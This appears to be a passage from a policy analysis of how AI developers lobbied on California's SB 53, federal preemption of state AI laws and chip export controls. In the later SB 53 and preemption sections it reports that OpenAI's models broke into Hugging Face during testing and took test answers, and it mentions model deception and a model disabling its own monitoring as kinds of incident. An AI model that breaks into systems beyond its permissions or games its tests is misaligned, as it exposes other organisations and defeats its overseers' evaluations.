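| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |

Wiener summed up the biggest change as "No liability" in his announcement of the July amendments, quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

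SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 1047, the state could collect its large penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, it can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework even if nobody is harmed. But a $1 million fine is only 0.005% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

### How opponents narrowed the bill

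SB 53 was tougher in July than in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version describes yearly independent audits that would have begun in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By the final committee hearing on 11 September, the bill no longer included the audits.

A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists this and other changes that lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". They also:

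- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- ended the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models from the public.

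The higher revenue threshold helps medium-sized developers but not the largest ones, the reverse of what the entry-barrier theory predicts. The other changes help every developer the law still covers, including the largest, so they fit corrosive capture much better than the entry-barrier theory.

This is unusually good evidence for the outcome test, because an official document links the weaker provisions to the bill's opponents. The document names the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Three more groups would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

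The analysis doesn't link particular changes to particular groups, and neither do the other records. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the industry made most of its complaints privately, in Wiener's office. The bill no longer imposed liability, so the complaints concerned paperwork, trade secrets and the patchwork of state laws. When the San Francisco Public Press sought records about the whistleblower changes, the committee released none of its direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits withholding them but doesn't require it. Wiener told the outlet he couldn't recall key details of the late changes. Anthropic had asked to remove contractors a year earlier, but any of the trade associations might have asked for that too.

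### Who backed SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the narrower text appeared. It was the only frontier developer the committee's analysis named as a supporter. The endorsement came before the final votes, in time for Wiener to show that a company he wanted to regulate could accept the law.

Anthropic (2025) said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It also wanted companies to give more detail about their tests, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. It made the last request days after lawmakers had ended the attorney general's power to do something similar. All three requests would strengthen the law, so Anthropic passes the amendment test on SB 53, at least judging by its public requests.

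Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 doesn't ask for liability or for the audits that lawmakers had just removed. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had called incentives to make safety plans effective "essential", because companies might otherwise publish weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 allows fines for ignoring a plan but not for having a weak one. Anthropic may have thought an imperfect law was better than another veto, or it may have been happy to lose the costly parts, and its letters fit either explanation.

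OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), that does not mention the bill by name. Lehane recommends that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it has signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

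OpenAI was asking for a safe harbor, and a safe harbor's effect depends on how closely the substitute rules match the bill's. The EU code also requires a safety framework, but Transformer pointed out that signatories don't have to publish it in full. Californians could therefore have lost the public disclosure that was the main point of SB 53. An agreement with a federal agency might have been an even weaker substitute, because OpenAI's letter doesn't specify what it would have to contain. On the amendment test, the proposal would clearly have weakened the bill. Lawmakers accepted a much narrower version, which lets a state agency designate a federal standard as an alternative if the standard meets certain conditions.

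In the letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers. OpenAI (2025) explained in an accompanying post that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This request does not fit the theory that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out.

Meta was milder about SB 53 than it had been about SB 1047. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a spokesperson said the company wanted regulation that balances safeguards with innovation, and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction". Meanwhile, a trade association that both Meta and Google belong to was opposing the bill unless lawmakers changed it. The committee's summary of positions doesn't mention Google itself. Neither company does well on the ally test, though Meta at least stated its own view.

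Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The public broadcaster KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

During the same months, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. It issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring.

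As part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that was among SB 53's official sponsors. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to deliver the subpoena. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others he had talked to about the company's restructuring. Both men denied that Musk funded their groups.

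Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind groups that had joined the dispute. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested harmonising it with other standards. But Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

It is normal to use subpoenas to find out whether an opponent in court has paid for outside support, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. That explains the questions about Musk's money, but it doesn't easily explain the demands for messages to legislators about a state safety bill or for the names of journalists. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit must pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, which makes criticising the company more expensive. Nobody has shown that the subpoenas changed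 SB 53, which passed with Encode still supporting it.

Kwon's description of OpenAI's position accurately reflects the form of its letter but is generous about the letter's effect. Fortune's reporter later wrote simply that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

### Existing practice or a first step

One reading of SB 53 is that companies accepted a law once it required little they weren't already doing. Anthropic more or less said so in its endorsement, and according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Resistance faded as lawmakers dropped liability, audits and large penalties. The cost test also supports this reading, because publishing a framework that a company has already written costs it almost nothing. Support for a law that requires so little is weak evidence of commitment to safety.

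Turning voluntary practice into law can still matter. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, which is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

SB 53 has already given outsiders a way to check a company's conduct against its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Calvin replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Fortune (2026) reported. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about a broken promise rather than a possible violation of law, though companies still write their own frameworks and can word them vaguely.

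The other reading is that companies helped to pass a first law that others could build on. New York and Illinois have since used it as a template, and Illinois added the yearly independent audits that California had dropped, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that still needs better incident reporting and a stronger system for checking companies' claims. Some people who worked on that report have since taken jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the report does point out these gaps in the law.

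Under this reading, only Anthropic deserves much credit, because it was the only large developer to back the bill while the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI's praise came later. By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was presenting the three state laws as progress towards "a common baseline" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, less than a year after asking California to let OpenAI comply by other means.

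SB 53 faced its first serious test that same month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. A state official told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, Mission Local reported. The law covers unauthorised access and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and covers deception by a model only outside tests designed to elicit it. Lawmakers had narrowed the list of reportable incidents in September 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents, which is probably why this incident did not have to be reported.

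Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is judging his own bill, but he has a good case based on its text. The bill would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own, or a developer's controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It made no exception for testing. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers fell far short of $500 million in damage. Even so, it would have had 72 hours to make that argument to the attorney general, and would already have been subject to yearly audits.

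In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face break-in but leaves out much else, such as a model that disables its own monitoring. The request still passes the amendment test, since every part of it adds a duty.

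The cost test is harder to apply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If lawmakers kept the $500 million threshold, most start-ups would be exempt from the duties, which would be more likely to hurt large rivals. OpenAI said it had already put in stronger safeguards at "great cost", so a law requiring them would mostly burden competitors that had not. California's attorney general was also investigating OpenAI at the time, which gave the company another reason to look responsible.

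In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, Nair reported. Wiener had predicted early in 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. If they do, the companies' letters on any audit bill will be better evidence of whether their politics fit their safety missions than their praise for SB 53, because an audit can find that a company's safety plan isn't working.

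## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could override SB 53 and similar state laws by including a preemption clause in a federal bill. OpenAI and Google have asked for such a clause since 2025, and Anthropic has set conditions for accepting one. All three say they would prefer a single national standard to fifty state ones, but a company could prefer that whether it wanted a strict standard or a weak one.

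A federal law that overrides California's disclosure rules for large developers would leave them with stronger rules if it also required yearly independent audits, weaker ones if it offered them a voluntary agreement with a federal agency, and none if it contained only the override. The amendment test therefore has to cover both what a company wants to remove and what it would accept instead.

Congress can also set a national standard and let states go further. The federal minimum wage is a floor of this kind, and many states exceed it. Most of the fight over AI has been about ceilings, which forbid states from adding stricter rules.

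### What companies asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House asked for comments on a national AI plan and received more than 8,700, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Several companies and industry groups used their comments to argue for federal law rather than a patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", as Lehane put it, telling officials about new capabilities and risks. In return, the companies would get liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, but Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier, so the request was aimed at future California legislation.

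The proposal clearly fails the amendment test, because a company that joined would have been freed from binding state duties without taking on any binding duties in their place. It also did poorly on the consistency test, because Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency less than two years before. OpenAI's main new argument was that Chinese developers would find state laws easier to escape.

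In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google was just as direct, asking the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It wanted a national framework focused on security and innovation, but listed no duties that the framework should place on developers. Google also fails the amendment test, though it was open about its position, writing that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI for too long.

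The six topics in Anthropic's ten-page submission did not include state law, according to the summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. The company's requests included more government testing of models and security standards at AI labs. Its silence on state laws is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have wanted to keep them but avoided mentioning them because Trump officials were then dismantling Biden-era safety policies (Axios, 2025), or it may not have cared about them.

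### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, without offering any federal rules in exchange. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. After its defeat, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that it "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". The Senate had voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That count overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority once it was going to fail. Still, some of the largest companies in the world wanted the moratorium and didn't get it, which is evidence that they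 don't write AI policy unopposed.

Republicans tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". His allies hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the plan, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Some Republicans had wanted exceptions for state laws that protect children or prevent fraud.

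Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). It also told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers still had to obey a state law unless a judge struck it down, but state legislators thinking about a new bill now had to consider the cost of defending it against the federal government.

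The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress that January for a compromise that would block certain state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Companies that want preemption would then get it before Congress writes the federal rules, and would lose most of their reason to help pass them. If Congress did both at once, those companies would have to accept federal duties to get preemption.

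The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that it imposed no obligations by itself. Under the framework, as described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could keep general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Because SB 53 regulates developers, a law that followed the framework would preempt it.

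### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, between the moratorium's defeat and the executive order, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

This is Stigler's version of capture, but Sacks cited no bill, amendment or document in his post to support the charge. His accusation fell well short of the standard Carpenter and Moss set for such claims, because he didn't show that policy had moved away from the public interest or that Anthropic had caused the shift.

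Amodei replied a week later without naming Sacks. His best evidence was SB 53's exemption for companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. He wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. The California committee's analysis attributes the threshold's final increase, from $100 million to $500 million, to pressure from the bill's opponents, so Anthropic can't take credit for the whole exemption. But the company did endorse the bill with the higher threshold, which a company trying to block newcomers would be expected to oppose.

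Amodei's other argument is weaker. He said that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sells to tens of thousands of them. But those start-ups mostly build products on Claude, while the charge of regulatory capture concerns start-ups that might train competing models. A company could easily want few such competitors even if it wants many start-ups as customers.

The timing also counts against Sacks's charge. According to OpenAI's submission, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year by March 2025, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. They plainly had their own reasons for writing them. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 don't fit the charge either, because most of them would have eased the bill's requirements for every developer it covered.

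Sacks could have argued more narrowly that Anthropic already had the kind of safety policy California was going to require, so the law added little burden, and that supporting it improved the company's reputation with customers who worry about risk. That would not show that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. That part of the accusation is about what the company's leaders believe, and neither man offered evidence that could settle it.

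### The terms OpenAI and Anthropic set in 2026

By June 2026 both companies had published detailed terms for accepting preemption. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to adopt the requirements that the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, with yearly independent audits of large developers. The government would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once a federal agency had the staff to do so. With all this in place, the paper says, Congress should override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

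This is a big change from the voluntary partnership of March 2025. OpenAI still wanted the state laws preempted, but it was now offering much more in exchange. The blueprint even opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, could evaluate a model and recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. With a yearly budget of $15 million, CAISI could miss deadlines often.

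Anthropic (2026) set stricter terms, writing that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the company's proposal. Even then, Anthropic wrote, the regime should override state laws only on the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. It also wrote that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. Anthropic thinks government should eventually have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it lists several options without choosing one.

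Anthropic's proposal would give contractors confidential channels for raising concerns, a reversal from 2024, when the company asked California to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules. Anthropic does better on the amendment test here than it did on SB 1047.

Demanding a law this strong is easy when Congress is unlikely to pass one, but Anthropic's position does burden the company. Until Congress acts, Anthropic has to comply with every state law it declined to have overridden.

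Neither company's terms would have required OpenAI to report the incident that embarrassed it a month later, when its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", but this one happened during testing. Anthropic's terms, like SB 53, would require developers to report losing control of a model only if someone died or was injured. If Congress had enacted either text and overridden state law, California could not have required reports of such incidents on its own.

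### What Congress proposed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire private assessors, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

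In exchange, the draft would place a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the federal rules. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a month of federal violations could bring fines about thirty times as large.

The same draft would strengthen some rules, weaken others and abolish others. Developers would face tougher duties on catastrophic risk than California imposes. California requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would override part of that law and have a federal agency write voluntary standards instead. Small developers would no longer have to publish summaries of their training data, and nothing would replace that duty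 for them.

Trahan's office says the draft bill would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing these laws and preempting them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the bill's wording could preempt all three.

Trahan's office also stresses that state attorneys general would share the power to enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would let federal officials freeze a state's lawsuit by filing their own. An administration friendly to a developer could presumably file a weak case and settle it, which makes state enforcement a much weaker backstop.

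Safety campaigners liked the draft's duties but criticized its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turns a floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling", as Roll Call reported. A coalition including the public employees' union AFSCME made the same objection in a letter published by Check My Ads. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

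OpenAI was friendlier. Lehane called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support, but he did not endorse it. Anthropic published its terms for preemption six days after the draft (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). The draft doesn't meet them, because it would override state laws on training data and watermarks, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

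Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would preempt new state laws on subjects such as outside audits and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

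The bill's history offers some evidence on the outcome test, though not about companies. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. The announcement quotes no AI company. Sponsors often say they listened, but the preemption did shrink after campaigners attacked it. The campaigners still weren't satisfied, as the title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

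In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that nobody had published a text, so its reach was unclear. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Cruz, who a year earlier had wanted to block state laws without replacing them.

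The power to block models would be a good test of OpenAI, whose June blueprint specifically rules it out. That power fits Anthropic's terms much better. A lobbyist involved in the talks was one of the sources for the Reuters report that Stan summarises, so some part of the industry evidently took part, but the report doesn't name the lobbyist's client.

House plans from November 2026 would instead make the federal rule a minimum and keep stronger state laws, as the campaigners had asked.

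The table sets out the proposals. "None recorded" marks silence, which is neither support nor opposition.

| Proposal | State laws it would remove | What would replace them | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws generally, for ten years | Nothing | Anthropic opposed; Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for it; OpenAI had sought relief from state frontier laws in March; xAI: none recorded |
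| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; a task force sues states | Nothing binding | None recorded |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard | None recorded |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, licensed assessors, daily fines | OpenAI: a productive step; Anthropic: published terms the draft doesn't meet; others: none recorded |
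| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New laws on audits, incident reports and similar duties | Federal versions of those duties, and emergency power to suspend models | None recorded |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Duty of care, power to block models | None recorded |
| House plans, November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rule | A federal minimum | None recorded |

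The consistency test is hard to apply when companies so often take no position. Google asked for preemption in general terms in March 2025, when preemption was not tied to any federal duties. Its position on a bill that combines preemption with audits or a power to block models would show much more about what it wants.

### How different the state laws are

The main argument for preemption is that developers can't cope with fifty sets of rules. OpenAI's figure of 781 bills is the best-known evidence for it, but it counts proposals, and most bills in any legislature fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state frontier bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding ones did not pass. The ones that passed were more modest and mirrored what companies already did.

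The three frontier safety laws that did pass are also quite similar, because New York and Illinois used SB 53 as a template. OpenAI's Lehane made the same point in July 2026, when he wrote that states whose laws mirror one another can create a "de facto national standard".

The patchwork argument is weaker if the states are already converging on one standard, because overriding their laws would then save developers little today. Lehane responds by warning of future "policy creep" as more states add their own provisions. He could be right, but a forecast of conflicting laws is a weaker reason to remove existing ones than an actual conflict would be.

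Differences between state laws also matter less than conflicts. A company that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois hasn't broken any rule in California, so it can comply everywhere by following the strictest version of each duty. It would be unable to comply with every law only if one state required something another banned. Neither OpenAI nor Google identified such a conflict in their requests for preemption.

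Neither Google nor OpenAI estimated the cost of state AI laws. Google cited a projection of data centres' electricity needs and a study of errors in software patents, but on state AI laws it only asserted that fragmented rules would slow development. OpenAI cited the number of state AI bills.

Suppose all fifty states passed their own frontier AI laws, and each law cost a developer $1 million a year in separate paperwork. The total of $50 million would be 0.25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million, just large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply. A true patchwork could therefore hurt medium-sized developers badly while barely affecting OpenAI or Google, though three similar laws would cost far less than fifty different ones.

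The argument is stronger for laws without a size threshold. Trahan's office points out that California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. A five-person company has no compliance department to keep track of fifty such laws. But in March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked specifically for relief from state laws on frontier models, which now mostly exempt small companies.

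In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan make a better argument than cost, which is that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines". A biological attack planned with a model in one state could kill people in every state, and federal agencies have classified information that California lacks. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate but not to stop California from doing so too, because a federal duty to test models works just as well if a state also requires audits.

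The need for votes might justify a ceiling. Jung argues that preemption can't pass without a bipartisan compromise, and the same may be true of federal safety rules, which need 60 votes in the Senate. If Republicans or the industry will accept audits only in exchange for overriding state laws, a legislator who cares about safety could reasonably agree. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, defended the FRONTIER Act in roughly these terms, calling it imperfect but something that could "actually pass this Congress".

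The terms of that bargain may have changed since he spoke. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place at first, though it may later produce a federal standard with tougher oversight. Companies that want preemption would then need votes from Democrats, most of whom objected to it, and would probably have to accept stronger duties than a deal in 2025 might have required.

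## National security: chip exports and limits on military use

OpenAI cited competition with China when it argued that it should be freed from state AI laws. Anthropic cites the same competition as a reason to keep American AI chips out of China, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there. Anthropic's and Nvidia's national security arguments about chips also suit their businesses, so their positions are weak evidence of their motives. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, however, Anthropic lost business by insisting on two limits on how the military could use Claude.

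### What export controls restrict

Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. His offer did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it considers licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

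The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. On $1 billion of H200 sales, Nvidia would pay the government $250 million.

Controls on direct sales to China don't stop a buyer in another country from smuggling chips in, or a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit both with the "diffusion rule", which capped chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

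### Where the companies stand

Anthropic argues that computing power largely determines who builds the most capable AI, and that an authoritarian government with the best models could gain a dangerous military advantage. In its 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for tighter export controls, including on a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with existing limits. It also wanted to keep the diffusion rule, with some changes. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

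Nvidia's chief executive takes nearly the opposite view. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips will buy Chinese ones, and that the money will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. The strength of this argument depends on how far behind those chipmakers are. Selling to China mostly helps Chinese AI developers if the chipmakers need ten years to catch up whatever the US does, but if they need only two, the controls delay China little and shut Nvidia out of a large market.

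Huang also told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Yet in 2025 Nvidia opposed writing that principle into law through the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. Nvidia said then that its American customers weren't short of chips, so the two positions are compatible.

| Company | Position since 2025 | How it fits the company's business |
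|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighten controls on China and stop smuggling | Competes with Chinese developers |
| Nvidia | Sell American chips widely, including in China | Sells the chips |
| OpenAI | Restrict China but ease exports to partner countries | Competes with Chinese developers and plans data centres abroad |
| Google | Accept some controls, but said the diffusion rule overburdened US cloud companies | Sells cloud computing abroad |
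| Microsoft | Opposed the diffusion rule's caps on partner countries; backed the GAIN AI Act | Sells cloud computing abroad and buys many chips |
| Meta, xAI | None recorded | Buy many chips |

OpenAI has also been less confident than Anthropic that export controls work. Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he doubted the controls would be enough to hold China back.

Every position in the table is one that a purely commercial company could have taken, so supporting chip controls on China doesn't pass the cost test. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba offer cheap models that compete with Claude and ChatGPT. If the controls keep them from buying the best chips, they have to spend more to train models of the same quality. The controls cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing. American developers may even gain, because AI chips need memory that is in short supply, and memory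 that doesn't go into chips for China can go into chips for them.

Anthropic may still be sincere about export controls even though its support for them fails the cost test, since a company that truly feared Chinese military AI would support the same controls. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which by its own account cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. It also kept criticising chip sales to China after Nvidia, an important supplier, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. These choices are better evidence of its beliefs than its lobbying for controls.

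### The chip bills in late 2026

Nvidia did well in 2025. Trump approved the H200 sales, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. In 2026 Congress turned against the company. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** gives Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
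- **Chip Security Act:** makes companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling.
- **MATCH Act:** presses allied countries to adopt similar limits on chipmaking equipment.
- **Remote Access Security Act:** extends export controls to renting chips from abroad.

In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

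*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were examining whether Nvidia chips had been unlawfully rerouted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

On the day of that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Three of the bills were then due to go into the final defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but let H200 sales continue case by case.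 By 4 December Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it.

Anthropic earns little credit for this under the outcome test. Its lobbying reports don't show what it asked for on these bills, and the scandal probably did more than Anthropic to persuade the last doubters. But the scandal isn't the whole explanation, because senators had added the AI OVERWATCH Act four months earlier. The record does show that Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, was losing in Congress despite spending heavily on the fight.

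### Competition with China as an argument

Companies draw contradictory conclusions from the same fear of falling behind China. Anthropic concludes that the US should sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia concludes that it should sell more. OpenAI and Google concluded in 2025 that the federal government should override state laws on frontier models. Outside the industry, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

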